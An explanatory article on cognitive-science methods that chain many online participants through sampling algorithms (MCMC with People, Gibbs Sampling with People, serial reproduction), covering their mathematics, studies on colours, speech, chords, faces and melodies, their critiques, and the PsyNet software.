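# Raja Marjieh's large-scale online experiments for mapping human representations

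## Mental representations and experiments that run as algorithms

Raja Marjieh is a cognitive scientist who studies mental representations, the ways a mind organises colours, sounds, words or faces. Researchers cannot observe a representation directly, so they infer it from people's judgments. With Nori Jacoby, Peter Harrison, Pol van Rijn, Tom Griffiths and others, Marjieh runs online experiments in which large numbers of people jointly carry out an algorithm borrowed from statistics by each answering a few simple questions. The researchers use the combined answers to map what people associate with a word, a sound or an image.

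The experiments run as algorithms because there are too many possible stimuli to test each one. To find out which colours people count as "lavender", or which chords they find pleasant, a researcher could in principle ask them to rate every possible colour or chord. One common scheme describes a colour by whole numbers for hue (0 to 360), saturation (0 to 100) and lightness (0 to 100), which gives about 3.7 million colours. A coarse grid would probably do for colour, since neighbouring shades look alike, but a face or a spoken sentence needs more dimensions, and every extra dimension multiplies the total. Ten levels on each of ten dimensions give 10 billion stimuli, which would take one person about 317 years to rate at one per second without breaks.

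An experiment's stimulus space is the set of all stimuli it can produce, and most of that space is usually irrelevant to the question being studied. In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) measured the relevant fraction for stick-figure animals with nine adjustable parameters, such as neck length and tail angle. The region that a participant treated as "giraffe" filled on average 0.004% of the space, and the regions for horses, cats and dogs ranged from 0.002% to 0.006%. Someone generating figures at random would get a giraffe about once in 25,000 tries.

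A researcher can also pick a few stimuli by hand to test a hunch, for instance that slow melodies sound sad. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), joint first authors Harrison and Marjieh, with Adolfi and colleagues, object that this relies heavily on what the researcher already knows. Results with the stick figures support their objection. An earlier study had restricted the parameters to a range that looked suitably animal-like, but only 0.4% of the figures that Sanborn and colleagues later collected from participants fell within it.

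### Two ways to describe a representation

A probability distribution over the stimulus space, here the space of colours, can represent what "lavender" means to people. Each colour x gets a non-negative score for how well it fits the word, and dividing every score by the total makes them sum to one. The result, p(x|c) for a category c, is high among the pale purples and close to zero among the greens. Theories of categories differ on the shape of this distribution. Prototype theories hold that people compare new things with a single typical member, which predicts one peak. Exemplar theories hold that people compare them with all the instances they remember, which allows several peaks, perhaps one for red apples and another for green.

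The other description is a similarity matrix, a table giving the judged similarity of every pair of stimuli. Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map on which similar stimuli lie close together. The number of judgments needed grows quickly, because n stimuli make n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 stimuli and 499,500 for 1,000.

The distribution gives an object's score as a member of a category, while the matrix gives the distance between objects. In a fruit experiment, Sanborn and colleagues asked eight people to pick the nearest neighbours of 90 coloured shapes, and for seven of them the resulting map grouped the shapes mainly by colour. A red apple and a green apple can therefore be far apart on the map while both score highly as apples. Neither description isolates what a person has stored in memory, because every judgment also involves a decision process. Sanborn and colleagues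 state that their method maps the combined effect of memory and that process.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

A distribution over 10 billion stimuli is hopeless to tabulate, but it is possible to draw samples from it, and the samples will pile up in the small regions that matter. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms for doing this by small successive steps. It came out of statistical physics in the 1950s. For a target distribution π, the procedure runs as follows:

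1. Start at any stimulus x.
2. Propose a candidate x* by making a random change to x. The change has to be symmetric, meaning that a step from x to x* is as likely as a step from x* back to x.
3. Accept or reject the candidate, with a probability that depends on how x* and x compare under π. After a rejection the chain stays at x, and x counts as a sample once more.
4. Repeat from wherever the chain now stands.

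The early samples (the "burn-in") reflect the arbitrary starting point, so the researcher discards them. After that, the chain visits each stimulus in proportion to its probability under π. A kernel density estimate, a smooth map of where the samples are concentrated, then approximates the distribution.

Several formulas will do for step 3. The one that matters here is the Barker rule, from a 1965 paper on the physics of plasmas:

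probability of accepting x* = π(x*) / (π(x) + π(x*))

Suppose the chain for "lavender" is at a greyish blue with π(x) = 0.2, and the candidate is a pale purple with π(x*) = 0.6. The chain moves to the purple with probability 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. If the chain were at the purple and the blue were the candidate, it would move with probability 0.25.

To see why this produces the right distribution, suppose the chain already spends its time in the correct proportions, 0.2 at the blue and 0.6 at the purple. Moves from blue to purple then occur at a rate of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and moves from purple to blue at a rate of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Because these rates are equal, the proportions don't change. Statisticians call this equality detailed balance. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so 2 and 6 would have given the same 0.75. This removes the need to add up π over the whole stimulus space,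 the step that made the problem intractable.

### A person in place of the acceptance rule

In an ordinary simulation, the computer can calculate π for any two states, but it can't do this for "lavender" because the distribution is in the participants' heads. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (MCMCP), presented in 2007, Sanborn and Griffiths proposed having a person perform step 3. The computer shows the current stimulus and the candidate as two unlabelled pictures, side by side, and asks which one belongs to the category. Whichever the person picks becomes the current stimulus for the next trial. This makes a chain in the experimental sense, a series of trials in which each response determines the next stimulus.

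The method works if people choose x* with the probability the Barker rule requires. Psychologists already used that formula, called the Luce choice rule, to describe how people choose between two options, and it had fitted experimental data well. Sanborn and Griffiths also derive it from Bayes' rule. In their derivation, a person is told that one of two objects, x* and x, comes from category c and the other from somewhere else. If the two objects are equally likely beforehand to be the category member, and "somewhere else" would produce both about equally often, then the probability that x* is the member is p(x*|c) / (p(x*|c) + p(x|c)), which is the Barker rule with the category distribution as its target.

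This derivation gives the probability a sensible person should assign to the purple, 75% in the example, but the algorithm requires the person to pick the purple 75% of the time. Someone who wants to be right should pick it every time. People do sometimes match their choices to probabilities, but motivated participants tend to be more consistent than that. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this by raising both terms to a power γ. With γ = 2, the person picks the purple with probability 0.36 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.9, and the chain samples from a distribution proportional to π squared. The peaks stay in place, but the spread around them shrinks by an unknown amount, so the width of an MCMCP distribution does not directly show how broad a category is.

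Harrison and colleagues prefer to replace probability matching with a model in which each stimulus has a value to the participant, consisting of a fixed part and random noise. The participant takes the option with the higher value on that trial. If the noise follows the extreme-value distribution that economists use in models of consumer choice, the choices follow the same formula, including γ. Sanborn and colleagues had mentioned this justification in 2010 as one of several. Making it the foundation is useful in practice because it covers questions such as "which chord is more pleasant?", where there is no category for a chord to belong to.

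Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on people, using a category whose distribution they had set themselves. They trained participants to tell "fish farm" fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from "ocean" fish, whose heights were evenly spread. Each of four groups learned a different bell curve. The participants then chose between pairs of fish, and the average height in the resulting samples agreed well with the curve their group had learned. The spreads tended to be too wide, perhaps because people misjudge heights slightly. The results call for some caution because the analysis left out 10 of the 50 participants. Eight of them were excluded because their chains never crossed one another, which was the test for whether a chain had settled down.

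The results for stick-figure animals were harder to check, because nobody knows the true distribution of "giraffe". Sanborn and colleagues averaged the figures from the chains and compared them with averages from a conventional task, in which people had labelled random figures as giraffe, horse, cat or dog. Another 80 people judged which average looked more like the animal. Most chose the MCMCP average for giraffes (99%), horses (73%) and dogs (69%), but only 25% chose it for cats.

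Two further assumptions can fail. The first is that a participant's category stays the same during the experiment. For one pilot participant it apparently changed, because the chains met and then drifted together, as if the test trials were altering the person's idea of the category. The second is that choices depend only on the two stimuli on the screen, though the method is fairly robust to violations of this assumption. If a participant sometimes keeps the old stimulus out of habit, the chain moves more slowly but settles into the same distribution. In simulations, a habit of picking the new stimulus widened the peaks but left them roughly in place. Mixing trials from several chains and categories helps counter both habits.

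### The cost of a binary choice

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so participants have to make many of them. In the stick-figure experiment, each of the eight participants made 999 choices per animal and spent between five and seven and a half hours on the whole study, and nearly half of the samples were discarded as burn-in. A slider with 100 distinguishable positions could in principle carry up to 6.6 bits per response. This is one reason Marjieh and his co-authors later replaced the binary choice with a slider, in a method they named Gibbs Sampling with People.

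In MCMCP, the experimenter must also decide how far a candidate should lie from the current stimulus. If the steps are too small, the two options look nearly the same, so people accept many candidates but the chain moves slowly. If the steps are too large, most candidates fall outside the category and people reject them. Sanborn and colleagues ran pilot studies to find a step size at which people would accept about 20–40% of candidates, and for the animals they settled on a typical step of 7% of each parameter's range. The right step size depends on the shape of the distribution, which the experiment is meant to discover. Choosing one is harder when a category has separate peaks, because small steps rarely cross the gap between them. In the fruit experiment, a fifth of the proposals were large jumps in shape or colour, but the chains still mixed poorly.

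Later researchers have worked on how to propose candidates. Photographs have no parameters to adjust, so in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) computed a rough similarity for every pair of images in a database. They linked each image to a handful of similar ones and drew most candidates from those neighbours. They also passed each chain through ten participants in turn, so that the samples represented a group. *PriorProbe* (2026), which applies MCMCP to facial expressions, uses a neural network trained to recognise emotions to choose the candidates, so that participants mostly see plausible faces. This should avoid many wasted trials, but participants will rarely see a face that the network scores low, even if they would have chosen it.

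### Marjieh and "Algorithms with People"

Marjieh came to this field from physics. He took a joint bachelor's degree in physics and electrical engineering at the Technion in Israel, followed by a master's in physics in 2018, and was still publishing on black holes and fluid dynamics in 2022. From 2019 to 2021 he managed Jacoby's research group on auditory perception at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, and the slider method dates from those years. He then began a doctorate in psychology at Princeton under Griffiths, who co-invented MCMCP. In October 2025 he described himself as a fifth-year PhD candidate. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has since named him a 2026 research fellow.

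In *New Behavioral Paradigms for Characterizing Representations*, a project page on his website, Marjieh argues that online experiments have become so configurable and adaptive that they "blur the line between behavioral paradigms and computer algorithms". He calls this perspective "Algorithms with People". If a representation is a subjective probability distribution, then any algorithm that samples from distributions is a candidate design for an experiment, provided some of its steps can be turned into questions that people can answer. The participant can also be an AI model. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) has a model that takes in images and text make the same two-way choices.

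The core idea predates the label. In 2010, Sanborn and colleagues were already writing about using people as elements in randomised algorithms, provided the researcher can predict how they will behave. That condition still applies, because the mathematical guarantee holds only as far as people's responses follow the assumed rule. Scale has changed most since then. Eight people in a laboratory could each run their own chains for hours, whereas online software such as PsyNet, which Marjieh's collaborations use, can give one person's answer to the next person as a starting point and keep many chains going at once. Sanborn and Griffiths had ended their first paper by suggesting Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that updates one dimension at a time, but wrote that it would need a clever way of getting people to supply those updates.

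## Gibbs Sampling with People

Gibbs sampling updates one dimension at a time, drawing its new value from the target distribution while the other dimensions stay fixed. In Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), participants supply the new values by moving a slider.

### One chain, step by step

A chain for "lavender" might run as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The computer picks a random colour, here a dark green with hue 120, saturation 80 and lightness 30.
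2. The first participant sees the colour and a slider that controls only its hue. The task is to make the colour match the word "lavender" as well as possible. The participant stops at hue 270, which gives a dark purple.
3. The second participant receives the dark purple with a slider for saturation, and lowers it to 45.
4. The third participant raises the lightness to 80, which gives a pale purple.
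5. The fourth participant receives the pale purple with a slider for hue, and the cycle starts again.

A sweep is one pass through all the dimensions. Each step yields a sample, and the early samples usually count as burn-in. The example is an across-participant chain, in which each participant takes only one turn. In a within-participant chain, one person makes all the adjustments.

Because the slider covers the whole range of a dimension, the experimenter has no step size to choose, and a chain can cross between two peaks in a single move if they differ on only one dimension. To get from pale pink to dark blue, a chain has to pass through something like pale blue or dark pink. If few people would choose those colours, the chain may stay near one peak for a long time.

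### From noisy choices to a sampler

Harrison and colleagues extend their model of noisy choices between two stimuli to a whole slider. Each slider position i has a utility U_i = ℓ_i + n_i, where ℓ_i is the fixed part and n_i is the noise, and the participant picks the position with the highest utility.

To find the probability of choosing position i, suppose first that its noise happens to equal ε. It then beats position j whenever n_j is smaller than ℓ_i − ℓ_j + ε. If the noise is independent across positions, the chance of beating all the others is the product of these separate chances. Averaging that product over every possible ε gives the answer. For bell-curve noise the average has no neat formula, but for the extreme-value distribution with scale 1/γ it comes to

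p(choose i) = exp(γℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(γℓ_j)

A large γ means little noise. If a slider has three positions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, then at γ = 1 the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. These add up to 11.11, so the best position gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%, of the choices.

| Utility | Chosen at γ = 1 | Chosen at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 2 | 67% | 87% |

A distribution over the whole stimulus space can be defined as proportional to exp(γℓ(z)), where z lists a stimulus's value on every dimension. When all dimensions but one are fixed, its probabilities along the remaining dimension are exactly the choice probabilities above. Each slider response is therefore the draw that Gibbs sampling requires. If the stimuli in a chain already follow this distribution, they still follow it after one dimension is redrawn. Because the noise gives every slider position some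 chance of being chosen, the chain converges to this distribution from any starting point.

When ℓ(z) is the logarithm of p(z|c), the chain samples from p(z|c) raised to the power γ, as in MCMCP, and the width of the peaks is just as hard to interpret. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), which also runs GSP on GPT-4, assumes that responses follow the category's probabilities, which means setting γ to 1. For a criterion such as pleasantness, ℓ doesn't have to be the logarithm of any probability, and the map records only how strongly people prefer some stimuli to others.

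### Aggregation

Several people can also respond to the same slider before the chain moves on. The average of ten responses varies less than a single response, so aggregation has much the same effect as raising γ. With enough responses, the chain moves to the best position almost every time. It then optimises instead of sampling, moving towards a nearby peak one dimension at a time. The researcher gets better examples of the category but loses information about how much people's ideas of it vary.

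Averaging works well if the responses cluster around one value. Suppose half the people adjusting "apple" set the hue to red (0) and half to green (120). The average is yellow (60), which nobody chose. Taking the highest point of a kernel density estimate avoids this, but it keeps only the larger cluster. Aggregation also lets researchers use one stimulus in several trials, which helps when stimuli take long to generate.

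### The colour study

The 2020 paper reports 25 experiments with 5,178 participants. In each of its four studies, one group of people produces stimuli through chains, and a new group rates them.

The first study used eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. It compared MCMCP (57 participants), GSP (53) and GSP with ten responses averaged at each step (312). Each method used five 30-step chains per word. Another 322 people then rated from 1 to 4 how well the resulting colours matched their words. Many of the MCMCP colours had little to do with the word. GSP reached good colours sooner and earned higher ratings, and averaging raised the ratings further.

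A slider trial takes longer than a choice between two colours, and collecting ten responses per step takes ten times as much participant time as collecting one. A reviewer of Harrison and colleagues' paper asked whether this might cancel GSP's advantage per response. When the team compared the methods by total participant time, plain GSP still clearly beat MCMCP. Aggregated GSP seemed to trail plain GSP at first and overtake it later, but its chains took so much longer that the two methods' time ranges overlapped too little for a firm comparison.

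A badly chosen step size might also have hurt MCMCP's performance, so the team tested five sizes with another 153 participants. They found little difference. Chains with small steps often failed to reach the right kind of colour, while those with large steps moved quickly but couldn't make fine adjustments. Changing the wording of the question made no visible difference either, though the researchers judged the colours by eye in both comparisons. Having ten people vote on each MCMCP choice helped only a little, since they were still choosing between just two colours.

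The ratings may also have favoured GSP because typical examples score higher, so a method that faithfully mapped a whole category, including its odd members, would score lower. To check this, the team had people rate 4,000 random colours, which gave an independent map of each word. MCMCP's peaks were in the wrong places as well as too broad, with extra peaks at red for "grass" and blue for "lemon". The reviewer who raised this thought the check largely answered the concern, but noted that other categories may have more separate peaks than colours do.

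Thirty steps is very short for MCMCP, given that each participant in the stick-figure experiment made 999 choices per animal. Some of the misplaced peaks probably come from chains that had not moved far enough from their random starting points. The study is good evidence that GSP finds suitable colours faster, but it does not show how the two methods would compare after long runs.

### Speech, chords and faces

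The speech study investigated what makes a sentence sound angry, happy or sad. Earlier research had mostly used recordings of actors, whose performances may be stereotyped. In this study, 110 participants adjusted recordings of three neutral sentences on seven dimensions: duration, the rate and depth of changes in loudness, and the level, range, slope and roughness of the pitch. Each person completed two within-participant chains of 21 steps. The chains began from the unaltered recording because random settings often sounded unrealistic. Most of the change came in the first sweep through the dimensions. The samples also contained relationships between features that studying one feature at a time would miss. For sadness, longer sentences tended to have rougher pitch (a correlation of 0.28), while for anger and happiness there was almost no correlation between the two.

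In the chord study, 134 participants used sliders to make three-note chords as pleasant as possible. The lowest note was given, and the two dimensions were the distances of the other two notes above it, from 0.5 to 11 semitones. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys, so Western tuning uses only whole numbers. The sliders also allowed values in between, but responses from the 50 chains peaked at whole numbers, most strongly at 4 and 7, and dipped at 1 and 6. One peak on the two-dimensional map was the major triad (4, 7), the most familiar chord in Western music. New listeners rated chords from later steps higher than those from earlier steps, and rated the peaks of the map higher still. Marjieh returned to musical consonance in a larger study in 2024.

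Faces have too many pixels to adjust one by one, so the researchers used StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images and had been trained on portraits from Flickr. They took the ten directions along which its internal codes vary most and gave each a slider. In the United States, 293 people used the sliders to make faces look attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful. The experiment ran 18 chains of 50 steps and averaged five responses at each step. One sweep through the sliders was generally enough to produce faces that raters found fitting. The exception was "trustworthy", which gave poor results in the main experiment and in two variants.

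### The noise assumption

The proof that GSP is a sampler depends on noise that is independent across slider positions and follows the extreme-value distribution. The exact shape of the distribution probably matters little, because Gaussian noise leads to similar behaviour. Independence is harder to defend, because someone who briefly favours one shade of purple will probably favour adjacent shades too.

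Suppose a person likes eleven slider positions equally, ten neighbouring purples and one blue, and no others. If the noise at each position is independent, the person picks a purple ten times out of eleven. If the ten purples share the same noise, the person picks a purple only half the time, and the map understates how broad the purple region is. Harrison and colleagues expect the effect of such correlations to be subtle and suggest modelling them in future work.

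Participants may also be influenced by their previous trials, especially if they make every adjustment in a chain themselves. To test this, the team repeated the speech study with across-participant chains and found broadly similar settings and ratings. People also don't try every slider position, although the model assumes they do. The researchers think this does little harm, because people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between the positions they try.

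One reviewer raised a problem that would remain even if the noise matched the method's assumptions. People judge tall trees to be more typical than average ones, although very tall trees are rare. A GSP map of "tree" could therefore show people's ideal tree rather than the trees they have seen.

### Pooled maps and individual people

Across-participant chains combine responses from different people, which raises the question of whose representation the map describes. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024), which uses a related chain method, states the usual assumption that participants are "identical Bayesian agents" with the same prior. Harrison and colleagues allow people to differ but treat the differences as noise.

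If half the participants picture a sunset as bright orange and the other half as dark purple, a chain can arrive at a bright purple that neither group had in mind. One person sets the hue to purple, and the next, who pictures orange, raises the lightness. The authors reply that each person contributes only once to a chain, so one person's taste cannot link its steps. But a person who prefers purple prefers all the purples on the slider, so differences between people violate the independence assumption within a single response.

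The team's experiment on dating preferences shows why pooling matters. The team asked 332 people to find the face of the person they would most like to date, and kept men and women in separate chains. The chains mostly ended on faces of the opposite sex. Pooled chains would have passed each face back and forth between people who wanted different things. Splitting the participants avoided this, but only because the researchers knew beforehand which groups to separate.

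*PriorProbe* offers some evidence on how much individuals differ, though it concerns emotions and uses MCMCP rather than GSP. It estimated how strongly each of 55 people expected to see each of seven emotions, then tried to predict how they would label ambiguous faces. A neural network alone predicted 23.9% of the answers. Adding each person's own expectations raised this to 37.1%, a bigger gain than adding the group average produced.

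Within-participant chains can map one person's representations, but each person has to do more work. Chater, Tsvetkov and Sanborn say methods such as MCMCP converge too slowly to be practical for individuals, so they use a neural network to steer people away from uninformative trials. GSP's speed should help, though the 2020 studies focused on groups even when they used within-participant chains.

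### Bias from the image generator

In the face study, participants could only choose among faces that StyleGAN produced. A reviewer doubted whether such results could separate people's representations from patterns in StyleGAN's training images. The main experiment tended to produce white men for "intelligent" and white women for "attractive", which could reflect either the participants' representations or the training images.

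The researchers had 286 people describe images from the training set, from StyleGAN with and without the restriction to ten directions, and from the chains. Men and women were about equally common at every stage. However, the men in the training images looked older than the women, and StyleGAN exaggerated the gap. Men also wore formal clothes and glasses more often, while women smiled more. Among the faces from the chains, glasses and formal clothes were associated with "intelligent", and smiles with "attractive" and "fun". A participant who associates glasses with intelligence could therefore move the slider towards men without holding any view about men and women. The generator is a plausible source of bias, but the experiment does not measure how much of the result the generator explains.

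*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* makes the related criticism that many of the StyleGAN directions are entangled, so one slider changes several features at once. It instead uses a newer image generator whose sliders are each meant to change one recognisable feature. The researchers picked 10 of 64 candidate sliders by hand, which makes the results easier to interpret but gives the experimenter more influence over them.

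Harrison and colleagues tried two other ways of finding directions in StyleGAN, with similar results, though only for "attractive". They also used a version of StyleGAN trained on paintings. The chains still found faces that seemed to fit the words, but they looked like painted portraits. Colours and chords largely avoid this problem because the researcher defines the dimensions directly. In *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, Van Geert and Jacoby (2024) argue that GSP can also handle many visual dimensions at once in research on aesthetics, where most studies had controlled only one dimension or used several without controlling them.

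### Who took part, and how others might use the results

All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 64% were men, and the average age was 35. The researchers screened for colour vision, vocabulary or headphones, depending on the study. In most experiments they also repeated a few trials and paid a bonus for consistent answers. These checks catch careless participants but don't make the group more representative. A reviewer pointed to survey evidence that Black and Latino Americans were underrepresented on the site, and added that aggregating responses makes minority views even less likely to appear in the final map.

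One face experiment admitted people from any country, and about half of its participants were Indian. Its three chains for "intelligent" ended on faces that included a woman and a man who was not white, whereas all three chains in the matching American experiment ended on white men. With so few chains, the difference could easily be due to chance, and "Gibbs Sampling with People" presents it only as a hint of cultural differences.

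The NeurIPS conference sent the paper to three ethics reviewers. According to the published meta-review, one found the discussion of social impact sufficient. Another worried that people would build datasets or image generators that reinforce stereotypes. The third argued for rejection, partly because reading character from faces has a dark history in physiognomy. The conference accepted the paper on condition that Harrison and colleagues explain that the maps describe the participants rather than any real quality of the faces, and discuss improper uses of GSP, such as generating datasets for machine learning. The programme chairs checked the final version before accepting it. In the published paper, Harrison and colleagues warn that careless use of GSP with a machine-learning model could disadvantage groups that already face discrimination, such as women and ethnic minorities.

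## Serial reproduction and the PsyNet software

In Gibbs Sampling with People, participants change a stimulus until it fits a word, whereas in serial reproduction they see or hear a stimulus and try to reproduce it accurately from memory. Each copy becomes the next person's stimulus, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction experiments in 1932. In one of his chains, an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl turned into a cat over successive copies. Bartlett thought that people's memories drift towards what their culture has taught them to expect, and that a chain exaggerates the drift.

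### Why a chain of copies reveals a prior

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, worked out what the end of such a chain measures. They treat remembering as a problem of inference. The stimulus x is a noisy version of some true state of the world, μ. A person has a prior p(μ), which gives the probability of each state before seeing anything, and the likelihood p(x|μ) gives the probability of seeing x if the true state is μ. Each turn in the chain then has two steps:

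1. The person infers the source of the stimulus. Bayes' rule combines x with the prior to give a posterior distribution, p(μ|x), and the person stores one value drawn from it.
2. The person produces a new stimulus, drawn from p(x|μ) with the stored value as μ. The next person sees this stimulus.

The chain is a Gibbs sampler because it alternately redraws μ given x and x given μ. In GSP the sampler moves between the dimensions of a stimulus, such as hue and lightness, whereas here it moves between a stimulus and its inferred source. As in GSP, each redraw leaves the joint distribution, here p(x|μ)p(μ), unchanged. Over many steps, the inferred sources therefore settle into the prior. The stimuli settle into what statisticians call the prior predictive distribution, which is the prior blurred by noise:

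p(x) = ∫ p(x|μ) p(μ) dμ

Suppose people reproduce the length of a line in millimetres. Their prior is a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The best guess at the source is then a compromise between the stimulus and the prior mean. It keeps a share of the stimulus's deviation from 50 equal to

λ = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

If the first line is 90 mm long, the expected length of the first copy is 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82 mm. The expected length then falls to 75.6 mm for the second copy, 70.5 mm for the third and about 54 mm for the tenth. Individual copies scatter around these values with a standard deviation that grows from 6.7 mm for the first copy to 11.1 mm for the tenth. In the long run the copies centre on 50 mm with a standard deviation of 11.2 mm, slightly wider than the prior because they include the noise.

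The chain changes more slowly when participants are more accurate. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, people would keep 96% of the deviation at each step, and the expected length after ten steps would still be 77. A short chain therefore reveals little if people find the task too easy.

### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes that everyone has the same prior. If priors differ, a chain can settle on stimuli that nobody expects, which can also happen with pooled GSP chains.

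The derivation also assumes that people draw a random value from the posterior. They might instead store the most probable source, or reproduce the stored value without adding noise. In the line example, storing the most probable source would reduce the final standard deviation from 11.2 to 8.3, while noiseless reproduction of a random draw would reduce it to 7.5. Doing both would remove all the randomness, so the chain would move to 50 and stay there. Xu and Griffiths show that the centre is the same in every case, but that researchers cannot use data from a chain to tell apart the three versions that keep some randomness. The location of a peak is therefore easier to interpret than its width, as with GSP.

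GSP participants look at the stimulus while they adjust it, change only one dimension, and aim for the best fit to a criterion. Participants in a serial reproduction chain copy a stimulus instead of looking for a good example, so serial reproduction should be less likely to return an ideal in place of an expectation, as GSP might for "tree". However, the hand or voice used to make each copy also introduces errors, and these accumulate along the chain too.

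Xu and Griffiths tested the theory by teaching people a prior. Two groups learned to recognise "fish farm" fish, with an average width of 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Participants then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to the same width. Each group ran 120 chains through 18 people, starting from evenly spread widths. The final averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm, which differed in the expected direction but by less than half as much as the trained averages. The team found a similar pattern when 40 people each copied their own earlier responses. In both experiments the final averages were lower than the trained averages, probably because people already had expectations about the width of fish. A further experiment without training found a general bias that helps explain this. A chain therefore reveals whatever prior people bring to the task, including parts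 that the experimenter did not teach them.

The same mathematics describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Analyzing Diffusion as Serial Reproduction* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that an idealised model's sampling procedure has the form of a serial reproduction chain, with learned data distributions as the prior. This explains why diffusion models work with many kinds of noise, provided that training adds the noise gradually.

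### Passing pictures through words

Most serial reproduction experiments use one medium, such as pictures or sounds. Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, alternated between pictures and words to test whether people bring the same prior to both. The stimuli were 7×7 grids of red and white tiles. In the picture-only chains, each person studied a grid for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In the mixed chains, one person described a grid in words and the next person built a grid from the description. The team recruited 348 people and ran 100 chains of each kind, with ten grids per chain, starting both kinds from the same random grids. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, completed the same number of chains.

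If people have the same prior for pictures and for descriptions, chains that pass through language should settle on the same grids as chains that don't. A difference between the two sets of grids therefore suggests that the priors differ.

Language made people's grids simpler. Checkerboards, squares and stripes were common in the mixed chains, while the picture-only chains produced more patterns that are hard to put into words. The team measured complexity by the balance of red and white tiles, by how hard it is to predict a tile from its neighbours, and by an estimate of the length of the shortest program that could draw the grid. No single measure is enough. For example, a checkerboard is very easy to describe, but it counts as highly complex on the first measure because it has almost equal numbers of red and white tiles. On all three measures, language simplified people's grids more than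 GPT-4's, although the evidence was weak for program length (p = 0.044).

Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict each grid's complexity from its verbal description. The predictions were more accurate for GPT-4's grids than for people's. The team concludes that visual and linguistic representations are closer to each other in GPT-4 than in people.

One problem with the comparison is that people in the picture-only chains worked from memory, whereas GPT-4 received the image with a request to transcribe it into ones and zeros. Its errors were misreadings, which may be weak evidence of what patterns it expects. The chains were also short, as the team acknowledges, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The finding about people is better supported because both of their conditions involved human judgment throughout, although describing a visible grid is also a different task from remembering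 a hidden one.

### Melodies in a network

Outside the laboratory, people hear many songs and repeat the ones they like, but participants in a simple chain cannot choose what they copy. Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues added this choice to a singing experiment, reported in *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025). Of the 2,404 participants, 1,931 sang and 473 rated the results.

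Each network had 49 positions, each linked to four others. A participant assigned to a position chose from its latest melody and those of its four neighbours, then sang the chosen melody back. Each melody had five notes. Software extracted the pitches from the recording and turned them into synthesised tones for later participants. All the networks started from the same random melodies.

The team compared three layouts: a square lattice whose edges wrapped around, a network that linked positions at random, and a modular network of seven groups of seven positions with few links between the groups. The average number of steps between two positions was 3.5 in the lattice, 2.8 in the random network and 5.9 in the modular one. Participants always had five melodies to choose from, so the task was the same in every layout, and they did not know they were part of a network.

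The researchers sorted 15,726 melodies into eight typical contours. In chains without neighbours, the most common contour after ten steps went up, down, up and down, and listeners rated it the least pleasant of the eight. In the networks, a contour that rose twice, fell and rose again grew from about 10% to about 30% of the melodies. This contour was one of the two that listeners liked best.

Network structure changed how the contours spread. Neighbours in the modular network shared a contour more often than neighbours in the other two layouts, but the modular network as a whole had the most variety because different groups had settled on different contours.

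To find out what produced these differences, the team removed one part of the process at a time:

- When the computer chose the melody at random and people only sang it, the modular network's lead in similarity between neighbours fell by more than half. Its lead in variety disappeared.
- When people chose a melody but the computer altered it with random errors, matched in size to those of real singers, the differences between layouts almost vanished.

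Both changes also made the melodies less pleasant. The network effects therefore depended on the combination of people's choices and their systematic singing errors. Each condition ran only three times, and the analysis pools successive steps that depend on one another, so the sizes of the effects are less certain than one would expect from the number of participants.

The result also means that a chain cannot measure priors alone when people choose which melodies to copy, because the final melodies reflect their tastes as well. Xu and Griffiths' proof covers people who copy whatever they receive.

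### How PsyNet organises an experiment

In the singing study, the software had to reserve each position for one participant at a time, process the recording and make the result available to the next participants. PsyNet is a Python package for experiments of this kind. Its main developers are Peter Harrison, Frank Höger, Pol van Rijn and Nori Jacoby, who built it on Dallinger, a framework for running virtual laboratories online. Dallinger automates server setup and includes a database and monitoring tools.

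A PsyNet experiment has a timeline, the sequence of steps that a participant goes through, such as consent, instructions, tasks and a final questionnaire. The timeline includes one or more trial makers, which select the participant's next task. Each task uses a node, which stores the current state of a stimulus, such as the three values that define a colour. A trial is one participant's response to one node. A network is a set of nodes that share a history. In a chain experiment, each chain is a network that gains a node whenever a step in the chain is complete.

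PsyNet can recruit people automatically through services such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its *Static experiments* tutorial describes stopping recruitment either after a set number of participants have finished or after each node has received enough trials.

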